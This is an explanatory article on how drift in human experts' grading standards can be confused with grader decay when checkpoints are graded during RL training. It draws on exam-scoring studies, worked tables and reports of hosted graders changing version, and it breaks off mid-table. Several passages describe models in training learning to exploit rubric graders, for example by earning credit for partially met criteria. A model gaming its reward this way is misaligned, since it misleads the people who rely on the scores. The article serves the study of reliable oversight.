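# Rater drift, anchoring and blinding when experts grade successive training checkpoints

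## Why experts grade successive checkpoints, and what their grades measure

Rater drift is a change over time in how a person grades. Someone marking two hundred essays may grade the last fifty more harshly than the first fifty without noticing, and testing organisations have long monitored their examiners for this. The same thing can happen when AI developers ask human specialists to grade a language model's answers at intervals during training. The developers use those grades to check an automatic scorer, whose marks steer the training. If the specialists' standard shifts over the weeks of grading, the developers may mistake that shift for a fault in the scorer.

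Few researchers have directly studied drift among experts who grade successive checkpoints. Most of the evidence comes from exam scoring, classroom observation, clinical trials and data labelling, and it applies to AI training only by analogy.

### From rubric to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score called the reward, and an update to the model makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can score answers by checking the final result or running tests. A program can't check an answer to a medical question or a research plan this way, so developers often use a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer to that particular prompt. A second language model, called the grader, then decides which criteria the answer meets.

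*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate a reward from a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid, and the grader marks each one yes or no. The reward is the total weight of the good criteria met and the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs, so it lies between 0 and 1. For example, an invented rubric for a question about a feverish child might require the answer to ask the child's age (weight 5), list the signs that call for urgent care (weight 3), and not recommend aspirin (weight −2). An answer that asks the age, omits the urgent signs and doesn't recommend aspirin earns (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. *CARE* (2026) uses a simpler version in which every criterion counts equally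 and the reward is the fraction met.

Experts could not grade every answer produced in training themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTER*, had physicians write 50 reusable criteria, from dosage accuracy to tone, and then trained models on 14,713 medical queries with eight sampled answers to each. A single pass through the data therefore produces nearly 118,000 answers, each judged on several criteria. The grader scores these answers, and the experts check a sample to see whether the grader can be trusted.

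### Why one check is not enough

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. Training changes the model's outputs, so a grader's test results on one checkpoint may not hold for later ones. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) compared a small training grader and a larger evaluation grader with a doctor's labels for 200 grading decisions on a medical model's outputs. The larger grader agreed better with the doctor, but that result might not hold after the model has trained for another few hundred steps.

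Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain the general mechanism for reward models, which learn from human preferences how to score outputs. Training moves a language model's outputs away from those the reward model learned from, until the reward model is scoring outputs unlike any it has seen. A language model applying a rubric has not learned from one fixed batch in this way, but it also has weaknesses, and reinforcement learning rewards the model being trained for finding them.

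Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far this can go by comparing graders with a panel of three stronger language models. On answers from a model that had not yet begun reinforcement learning, a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. They then trained the model against that grader and, every 25 iterations, measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Over training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The grader stayed the same throughout, and only the answers changed. Its most common mistake was to pass a criterion with two required parts when the answer contained only one. A stronger grader, which started at 92% agreement, showed no upward trend, though the panel still rejected between 15% and 28% of its new credits.

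The rising share is an example of grader decay, a real loss of accuracy as training changes what the grader has to score. The rubric itself can also be flawed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model whose rubric score rose while a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained version. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same disagreement even with their stronger grader. Experts who only check individual criteria would miss it, which is a reason to ask them for an overall grade as well.

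### A protocol that keeps going back to the expert

The obvious response is to consult the experts again during training. *RAR^2* (2026) compares expert assessments with the training signal as training proceeds and reports more than 95% agreement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) structures the whole training run around repeated consultations with experts.

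In one version of the protocol, the expert first grades outputs from the current checkpoint, giving each a written critique and a score from 0 to 100. A language model turns ten of the graded examples into a rubric for an automated grader. The model then trains against that grader for 50 steps at a time, and after each round the expert grades about 100 new outputs. When the expert's average score falls by more than one standard deviation from the previous round, the team stops training and builds a new rubric from fresh outputs. For a small model learning to write short stories, the team rebuilt the grader four times and used about 3,000 expert gradings, about a fiftieth as many as training directly on the expert's scores had taken.

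The return visits were needed because, without them, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, while the model went on optimising for the grader. Ye and Benton also found that the correlation between the grader's scores and the expert's declined as training went on.

In these experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the human expert. The model was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for a second task, planning AI safety experiments. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Averaged over 100 outputs, that noise shrinks to about half a point. A fixed model under a fixed prompt also doesn't change how it grades because of fatigue, earlier batches or boredom with a certain kind of ending. Ye and Benton could therefore read a fall in the expert's average as a fall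 in quality, but a developer who runs the same protocol with a panel of doctors over two months can't assume that the two are the same.

### What an expert's grade contains

Write *k* for the checkpoint and *t* for the round, meaning one period of expert grading. The average score that the experts record is then

**E(k, t) = Q(k) − s(t) + noise**

Q(k) is the quality of checkpoint *k*'s outputs, defined as the average grade the experts would have given them if they still graded exactly as they did in the first round. s(t) is the experts' severity in round *t*, or how far their grades fall below that first-round standard. Severity is zero in the first round by definition, and a negative value means the experts have become more lenient.

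Let G(k) be the grader's average score on the same outputs, on the same scale. The quantity a developer can actually see is the grader–expert gap, and apart from noise it works out as

**G(k) − E(k, t) = [G(k) − Q(k)] + s(t)**

The bracketed term is the grader's error, which the developer wants to know, but the gap also includes the experts' severity. A widening gap may mean that the grader has become too generous, that the experts have become stricter, or both. If the grader and the experts both become more lenient, the gap may hardly change. Grading more outputs reduces the noise but does not remove the effect of severity, because the same severity affects every grade in the round.

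The usual schedule makes the two terms impossible to separate. Experts grade each checkpoint when it is ready, some weeks after the previous one. After six rounds the developer has six average expert scores. These depend on six unknown qualities and five unknown severities (the first severity is zero), and six equations cannot determine eleven unknowns. For example, if Q and s in the fourth round were both higher by the same amount, every recorded average would be unchanged.

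Developers still have a good reason for this schedule. The grader is about to be wrong on the newest outputs, so those are the ones worth an expert's time. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training from human feedback, writes that labelling firms typically deliver comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, ideally on outputs from the latest models. The checkpoint therefore advances with the week. This order is partly forced, because experts can't grade a checkpoint before it exists, but they can regrade old outputs later, which is the starting point for most of the remedies.

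Research methodologists call this problem "instrumentation". In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley discuss studies that measure a group, do something to it, and measure it again. Checkpoint grading follows the same design, with further training between the measurements. Campbell and Stanley list changes in the measuring instrument as one rival explanation for any difference. A spring scale may stretch, or an observer may learn or tire. When essays are graded, the standards may shift between the first set and the second, so they suggest shuffling the two sets together and hiding which came first.

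A teaching example in Athabasca University's *Instrumentation* shows how an innocent change in the way a rater observes can confound a comparison. A student teacher scores how children respond to a stranger's lures, starting with all the untrained children and then moving to those who have watched a safety video. Partway through, he finds that he can see and hear better from outside the building than through an open window. The trained group averages 3.4 and the untrained group 1.2, but he cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the video and how much from the better hiding place.

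Testing organisations face the same problem each time they reuse a question from an earlier year. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) warn that a change in scoring between two occasions biases the estimated change in performance, and that in extreme cases the testers must drop the question. They add that the same issues arise when people produce one set of scores and an automated scorer produces the other, which is close to the checkpoint case.

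### Drift in level, in consistency and in what counts

So far severity has been a single number per round. That describes drift in level, where every grade moves up or down by about the same amount. Such drift distorts averages, including the expert average in Ye and Benton's stopping rule, so a panel that has become stricter could halt a training run that was going well. It does not affect their correlation measure, because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation.

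Drift in consistency has the opposite effect. If the experts grow careless, or start to differ more from one another, without becoming stricter on average, the noise term grows. The average gap barely changes, but the correlation between grader and experts falls, and so does the share of yes-or-no decisions on which they agree. Anyone watching only the correlation and the agreement rate would conclude that the grader was failing.

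Drift in how much each quality counts is the hardest kind to handle. An expert's overall grade is in effect a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy, completeness and brevity, and the weights can shift. Severity then depends on the checkpoint as well as the round, so s(t) has to become s(k, t). In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, training made answers more complete, but judges working without a rubric rated them less concise and less accurate. An expert who had gradually lost patience with long answers would mark such a late checkpoint down heavily and an early one hardly at all, so no single correction per round would fix the grades. Similar drift occurs in exam scoring. Measurement Inc., a test-scoring company, found that essay raters became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient over time, depending on the trait they were scoring, although the cumulative effect on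 students' final scores was under one point on scales several hundred points long.

Exam researchers divide drift a little differently. Wolfe, Myford, Engelhard and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, studied the marking of an American school examination in English literature and looked for changes in severity, in accuracy and in the use of individual scale categories. Severity is drift in level, and accuracy is close to consistency. The last category covers habits like avoiding the highest and lowest marks. An expert who grades checkpoints this way shifts level depending on quality, grading weak outputs leniently and strong ones severely, so the grading becomes more severe as the model improves.

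An expert's later standard may be better than their first, because in round one they haven't yet seen what the model will learn to do. *CARE* points out that a rubric can fail to cover exploits that only emerge during training, and an expert's first idea of a good answer can have the same gap. A doctor who has learned by round five to spot a confident paragraph that commits to nothing will rightly grade it lower than she would have in round one. The equation still records this as positive severity, because s measures how far a standard has moved from its starting point, not whether it has improved.

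Making such changes openly helps. Wang and colleagues ask their experts to decide, for each disagreement with the grader, whether the answer is really bad, the grader misjudged it, or the rubric or underlying criterion is at fault. The experts can propose a new criterion or a different weight, but the shared criteria stay fixed until the training run is over. The standard still changes, but each change is dated and written down, and the team can regrade earlier outputs by the new version.

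## How drift can look like grader decay or hide it

A change in the experts' standard can make a sound grader look faulty or a faulty one look sound. The two invented cases below each have four checkpoints, one round of grading per checkpoint and a scale from 0 to 10. They leave out noise.

### A sound grader that seems to inflate its scores

In the first case, the model improves steadily and the grader's average matches the true quality at every checkpoint, but the experts become 0.3 points stricter each round.

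| Checkpoint | True quality, Q | Grader's average, G | Experts' severity, s | Experts' average, E = Q − s | Visible gap, G − E | Grader's real error, G − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

The developer sees only G, E and the gap between them. The grader's scores rise by 1.5 points and the experts' by 0.6, as the developer would expect if the model were learning to exploit the grader. Those three columns would contain the same numbers if the experts had held their standard, quality had reached only 5.6 and the grader had inflated its scores by 0.9.

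### A failing grader that seems sound

In the second case the grader really does become too generous, and the experts become more lenient at the same time.

| Checkpoint | True quality, Q | Grader's average, G | Experts' severity, s | Experts' average, E = Q − s | Visible gap, G − E | Grader's real error, G − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.6 | −0.3 | 5.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
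| 3 | 5.4 | 6.1 | −0.6 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The grader overrates the last checkpoint by 1.2 points, but the developer sees a gap of only 0.3 between the grader and the experts. The experts' average also rises between the third and fourth checkpoints, although quality has started to fall, so a rule that stops the run when that average drops would not trigger. Drift also raises the correlation across the four pairs of averages to 0.99, from the 0.80 it would have been if the experts had kept their first-round standard.

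This pattern can arise without a coincidence, because a model that learns to write answers that look thorough could get higher scores from both the grader and the experts. In either case, the experts could detect the drift by regrading some first-round outputs, whose quality can't have changed.

### What each measure picks up

Besides the average gap, developers can usually calculate the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts', count how often the two match exactly, or compare how many outputs each passes at a fixed mark. The table shows how different changes affect these measures when the grader and the experts agree closely at the start.

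| What changes | Average gap, G − E | Correlation within one checkpoint | Exact agreement | Experts' pass rate at a fixed mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts become equally stricter on every output | Rises | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Experts become less consistent | No change on average | Falls | Falls | Can rise or fall |
| Experts bunch their grades near the middle of the scale | Rises for strong outputs, falls for weak ones | Little change if the order of outputs stays the same | Falls | Depends on the pass mark |
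| Experts give more weight to different qualities | Depends on the outputs | Usually falls | Usually falls | Depends on the outputs |
| Grader becomes equally more generous on every output | Rises | No change | Falls | No change |

Stricter experts and a more generous grader differ only in the last column, the experts' pass rate. In practice that rate does little to distinguish them, because it also changes with the quality of each new checkpoint.

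Suppose the grader and an expert both give ten outputs the scores 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and the pass mark is 6. A month later, the expert regrades the same outputs and scores each one point lower, while the grader's scores stay the same. The two sets of scores still correlate perfectly, but the average gap has risen from 0 to 1 point and exact agreement has fallen from 100% to 0%. The expert now passes four outputs instead of six.

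Differences between raters have the same effect. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored 148 team submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was close to zero because it counts differences in raters' averages as disagreement. The raters' scores still correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. A developer who reports only alpha could conclude that the raters' scores were almost unrelated, and one who reports only correlation would miss how differently they used the scale.

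Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that some raters on an American literature exam became more or less accurate as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the score categories. Experts can also create a gap by bunching grades near the middle of the scale, which Jin and Eckes (2022) call centrality. If the experts in the first invented case had moved every grade halfway toward 5, instead of becoming uniformly stricter, their averages would have been 5.0, 5.25, 5.5 and 5.75. The final gap would have been 0.75, even though the grader was sound.

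### When experts become less consistent

How far inconsistent grading lowers the correlation between grader and experts depends on the reliability of the experts' grades, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between outputs. The relationship, known as the attenuation formula, is

**observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability**

The true correlation is the one the grader would have with noise-free expert grades. Noise in the expert grades lowers the measured correlation because it increases their spread, which the correlation divides by, without increasing their covariance with the grader's scores.

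If a grader's true correlation is 0.8 and the experts' reliability is 0.81, the developer observes a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If reliability falls to 0.64, the observed correlation falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, though the grader hasn't changed. When the outputs' real quality has a standard deviation of one point, reliability falls this much if the noise in each grade grows from about half a point to three quarters of a point.

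*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.093 for human ratings averaged by occupation. Under the formula's assumptions, even a perfect automatic judge would correlate with those averages at only about 0.30.

Reliability can also fall when the experts are no less careful. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimated the reliability of summary coherence ratings at 0.56 for one expert and 0.79 for the average of three. If a grader's true correlation with expert judgment were 0.8, cutting the panel from three experts to one would therefore lower the measured correlation from 0.71 to 0.60. Training can have a similar effect by making the outputs more alike, because the same amount of noise then makes up more of the variation in the experts' grades.

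To correct for noise, the developer can have two experts independently grade some of the same outputs, estimate reliability from how well they agree, and divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) does this for a model that predicts how safe streets look to people. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.262 by 0.737, the square root of the reliability, gives a corrected correlation of 0.355. For checkpoint grading, the developer needs to estimate reliability again in every round, since an old estimate would not reflect any later loss of consistency.

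Pass-or-fail grades have the same problem. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time, the experts are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 86% of decisions. If the experts' accuracy drops to 85%, agreement falls to 78%, even though the grader hasn't changed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that treating human labels as the truth measures a judge's agreement with the annotator, not its correctness. Random errors can also change the experts' pass rate. If most outputs deserve to pass, the experts will wrongly fail more outputs than they wrongly pass, so their pass rate will be too low.

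### When experts reward different qualities

Experts can remain consistent and still agree less with the grader because their priorities have changed. Suppose accuracy and conciseness vary independently and by equal amounts across a set of outputs, and the grader measures only accuracy. If the experts weight accuracy and conciseness 4 to 3, the grader's correlation with them is 4/√(4² + 3²), or 0.8. If they reverse the weights, it falls to 0.6. The grader measures accuracy as well as before, but the experts now give more weight to conciseness, which it never measured.

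The attenuation formula can't correct this, because the experts' ratings are no noisier than before. Narayanan's study shows how large the effect can be. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems. The scores of a single unchanged language model correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

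Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings as poorly as the model did, and both panels' averages were reliable. One clue is Narayanan's finding that differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, which depended much more on the source article. If experts' grades came to depend on the prompt in this way, the experts could agree with one another and still be unable to tell a good checkpoint from a bad one.

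These were different people working under different procedures, and the study doesn't identify why they diverged. A single panel of specialists probably wouldn't change this much in a few weeks. But a drop in correlation may mean that the experts' priorities have changed, even if the experts agree well with one another.

### When the grader changes too

The cases so far assume that the grader stays the same. A developer can make sure of this by saving the grader's weights, prompt and settings, then re-running it on old outputs. If the new scores match the earlier ones, apart from small random differences, the grader hasn't changed, although it may still be wrong about new kinds of output.

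Many graders, however, are hosted models, which a provider runs and the developer reaches by name. If the provider changes the model, the gap has three parts:

**G(k, t) − E(k, t) = [G₀(k) − Q(k)] + v(t) + s(t)**

G₀(k) is the average score the original grader would give checkpoint *k*, and v(t) is how much more generously the current version scores the same outputs. Re-scoring saved outputs gives an estimate of v(t). When a hosted model also stands in for the expert, as in Ye and Benton's experiments, an update to that model would change s(t) as well.

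Providers sometimes announce these changes. Google (2026) wrote in its developer changelog of 8 October that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who used Gemini 3.7 Flash as a grader and missed the notice would be grading with the new model under the old name.

Dated model names are supposed to prevent this but may not do so completely. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked a dated version of GPT-4.1 to make investment decisions about start-up founders, using identical prompts in September 2025 and a year later. The overall pattern of nine measured biases had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single bias had clearly changed under the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later detected no difference. Facchini also notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, infrastructure changes a few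 times a year can alter a model's output.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a more abrupt case. A dated snapshot of GPT-4o, used as the evaluator, strongly affected an agent's preferences in eight runs in May 2026 but had no effect in eight identical runs in June. The paper infers that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

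Such changes seem to depend heavily on the provider. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and looked for shifts in the probabilities of the reply's first word or word fragment. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 models. At the average rate, there would be about one change for every seven hosted models during a two-month grading campaign. Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected models with downloadable weights, and a developer could avoid such changes by running the grader on its own computers.

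To see how much a new version can matter, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited language models that score student essays, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Brazilian practice essays, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays. The Brazilian essays allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer model.

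| Older and newer model | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

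All five changes in average score were larger than chance would explain, and newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient. The largest change, 133 points, would be 1.3 points on a 10-point scale, which is more than the experts' total drift in the invented cases. But no correlation with human scores changed by more than 0.03.

Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, changed in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli had predicted instead that this drift would be silent, meaning that scores would shift while kappa stayed the same. A developer who tracks kappa may therefore notice a new version, but can't tell from kappa whether the grader has become stricter or more lenient.

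Severity matters most at a pass mark. With the mark at 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human graders but failed with Nova Lite. Adjusting its scores by the average difference from human scores on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of the essays then passed when they should have failed. A single adjustment may also stop working as a model improves. The language models were harsher on better essays in two of the four sets of English essays, and harsher on worse essays in one.

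Re-scoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change needed about 100 essays. Developers should also save the old scores, because they may lose access to the old grader, as Sunkavalli did when Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study. These comparisons are between differently named models on one platform, so they show how much a new version can change the scores, not how often providers change a model without renaming it.

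### The wrong decision that each error invites

Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI job interviewer in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They warn that a firm can mistake the effect of a new reviewer for a decline in the agent, or keep trusting an old evaluation after the agent has changed. Developers who grade checkpoints can make similar mistakes.

In the first invented case, the developer may stop a run that is still improving or replace a grader that works. If the developer builds the new grader from the experts' latest grades, their extra 0.9 points of strictness become part of the reward. The gap then closes, so the replacement appears to have worked.

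In the second case, the developer may keep training against a grader that is 1.2 points too generous. The developer may also release the fourth checkpoint because it has the highest expert average, even though the third was better.

If the experts have become inconsistent, the team may spend weeks rewriting the grader's instructions when having two experts grade each output would do more good. If the experts' priorities have changed, the team may adjust the grader to match without asking whether it wants the new priorities. If the experts have merely grown tired of long answers, the next checkpoints will learn to leave things out.

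If the grader is updated without the developer noticing, the model being trained can seem to improve because the new version is more lenient, or to decline because it is stricter. In Sunkavalli's data, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two scorings of the same essays would have made the students' writing seem to worsen by 133 points.

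## How expert standards change over a long grading campaign

Experts' standards can change as they learn the rubric, get tired, start to find the task easy, or revise their idea of a good answer after seeing the outputs. These causes act over different lengths of time and don't all shift grades in the same direction. Researchers have measured most of them in people grading essays, lessons, speech or images, so the figures indicate what can happen to a panel of experts but can't predict how far a panel grading checkpoints will drift.

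### A classroom study with two clocks

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied 12 raters who scored the lessons of 458 middle-school teachers over nearly two years. The raters used the Classroom Assessment Scoring System, which scores aspects of teaching, such as behaviour management, from 1 to 7. Every third week they did a calibration exercise meant to keep their scoring consistent with a common standard.

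When raters score lessons live in the classroom, each lesson is taught and scored on the same day. If average scores fall between October and April, the teaching may have become worse or the raters may have become stricter, and it is hard to tell which from the scores alone. A developer who grades every checkpoint as soon as it is ready has the same problem.

The raters also scored recordings, so a lesson could be scored well after it was taught. Researchers can therefore measure changes in teaching by comparing lessons from different months that were scored in the same week, and changes in the raters by comparing the scores they gave in different weeks to lessons from the same month.

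Suppose teaching improves by 0.2 points between October and April while the raters become 0.5 points stricter. The average live score falls from 4.0 to 3.7, so the teachers seem to have got worse. The raters then score half of each month's recordings in June, when they are 0.6 points stricter than in October, and the other half in December, when they are 0.9 points stricter than in October.

| Month of lesson | Average when scored in June | Average when scored in December |
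|---|---|---|
| October | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| April | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Both columns rise by 0.2 from October to April because teaching improved. Both rows fall by 0.3 because the raters became stricter still. Since the live average fell by 0.3 while teaching improved by 0.2, the raters must have become 0.5 points stricter over the same months. A developer who saves a model's outputs already has the equivalent of the recordings.

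Casabianca and colleagues studied raters who scored teaching quality over nearly two years. The trends in teaching quality were small, but rater drift was very large during the raters' first days of observation and continued throughout the scoring. The estimated differences in severity between raters grew, despite the calibration exercises.

The trends still accounted for only a modest share of the variance in scores. Lasting differences between raters, their errors on particular lessons and unexplained variation each contributed more. But drift that explains little of the variance in single scores can still greatly affect a comparison of averages. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 1 point and severity rises steadily by half a point over a campaign. The drift then accounts for about 2% of the variance in grades. If the experts grade 100 outputs in the first round and 100 in the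 last, chance typically shifts the difference between the two averages by about 0.14 points, while the drift shifts it by 0.5.

The early drift is a particular problem for checkpoint grading because the first round usually serves as the baseline. If experts behave like the classroom raters, their standards will change fastest during that round. If they first practiced on outputs that don't count, some of that change would happen before they graded the first checkpoint.

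### Settling into the rubric

New raters have read the rubric but have seen few borderline answers. As they learn how others grade these answers, their own grades should move toward the common standard, rising if they began too strictly and falling if they began too leniently.

*Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report for England's National Assessment Agency, examines how the agency's markers scored the 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. At intervals, they marked pieces for which an expert panel had already set the true marks. On the shorter of the two writing tasks, new markers began an average of 0.9 marks below the panel, and experienced markers 0.4 below. By the fifth check, the new markers' average had risen by half a mark and the experienced markers' by a quarter of a mark. Most of the other changes in severity were too small to distinguish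 from chance.

The new markers became half a mark more lenient after the first check, but their marks also moved closer to the true ones. If a panel of experts drifted in the same way, the model would seem to improve by half a mark over the first few checkpoints even if it hadn't changed.

The English markers had a strong reason to move toward the panel's marking, because they knew that the agency was checking them and that they could lose the job if they marked poorly. The checks also used small samples of pupils' work, so they may not represent the rest of the marking.

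Experienced people may need little time to settle into a standard. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers learning to score a language test. In their first session, before any training and before they had seen the rubric, their severity and consistency were already typical of working raters on such tests. Davis suggests that the example responses they were given in that session may have been enough for them to apply the scale. Training then increased their agreement.

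Language teachers, however, have years of practice at judging learners' speech. A doctor may be just as expert in medicine but never have had to decide whether a chatbot's correct but rambling answer deserves a 6 or an 8. A panel of doctors might therefore benefit more from good examples at the start than from another page of written criteria.

Settling can also bring raters closer together. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated the severity of essay raters on California's Golden State Examination in five successive periods. The raters' severity drifted toward the mean. During scoring, the researchers gave feedback to the table leaders, who interpreted it and reported it to the raters.

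Hoskens and Wilson had planned to compare this feedback with a control condition, but the comparison failed, they believed because of contamination among the table leaders. The convergence might therefore have happened without the feedback. They also found signs that raters favoured extreme scores or particular categories, though these habits were hard to detect over short periods.

Experts can also appear to converge by chance. An expert who seems unusually strict in round one may have made a few harsh judgments, and will probably look closer to average in round two without having changed. Real convergence would also reduce the spread of severity across the whole panel, after allowing for noise. A developer should check that spread before concluding that a meeting or feedback session has worked.

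### Fatigue within a session

The best-documented effect of fatigue over a few hours is a loss of accuracy and consistency. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared four work schedules for 72 raters of the TOEFL speaking test, an English exam. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers, including 5,446 with known true scores. On average, raters with shorter shifts or sessions were more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent raters worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions.

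The time of day may affect grading separately from the length of the shift. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examined 1,329 raters of short written answers in American school tests. Raters on the evening shift made slightly larger errors than those on the day shift, by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 2, although their shift was shorter (3.75 hours rather than 6.5). Even so, developers who hire specialists to grade after a day at the hospital may want to record the time of each grade.

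Some larger changes have been found in image labelling. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small pictures of animals and vehicles. They found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session.

The nine are a small fraction of the more than 2,500 people who each labelled 200 images for the dataset, which Peterson and colleagues released in 2019. Someone whose accuracy stayed at 90% throughout would still show a fall of more than 10 points a little under 1% of the time, so chance may account for some of the nine. These cases are better evidence that an attention check can miss a large decline than that such declines are common.

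Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 per hundred healthy cases. An expert who became similarly quick to see faults would give lower grades. The fall in specificity alone isn't enough to determine whether the radiologists had become worse at telling the cases apart or more cautious, because more cautious radiologists would also have caught more cancers.

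In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analysed records from a large American university and also found that work graded later tended to receive lower scores. Comments on later work were more negative and less polite, and the quality of the grading fell.

UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024) explains that the course software listed students alphabetically by default, so the same students tended to be graded last each time. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students with surnames later in alphabetical order* gives the gap between early and late surnames as 0.6 points out of 100, equivalent to 0.06 points on a 10-point scale. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, though the papers a grader has just read could also affect the next score.

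A small fatigue effect that resets each morning may do little harm when every session covers one checkpoint and lasts about the same time, because it lowers all the averages roughly equally. It becomes a problem if sessions grow longer, or if the experts always grade the newest outputs last. Training can also make fatigue worse by making answers longer, so that grading 100 of them takes more reading in round six than in round one.

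Labelling can deteriorate over weeks as well as hours. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students were native speakers and had trained together on 65 tweets.

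Over seven batches, the students' agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 to 0.60. With five possible labels, that corresponds to two students choosing the same label about 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

Haste does not seem to explain the drop in agreement. The typical time per tweet did fall, from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and they had stopped speeding up before agreement dropped sharply. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

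Abdulmumin and colleagues next looked for "autopilot", in which a bored annotator keeps choosing the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the students. This is weak evidence of boredom, because runs would average about 1.6 if labels came in random order in the proportions of the finished dataset. A few more neutral tweets in the later batches could therefore account for much of the growth.

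The strongest predictor was how far apart in time the three students had labelled the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
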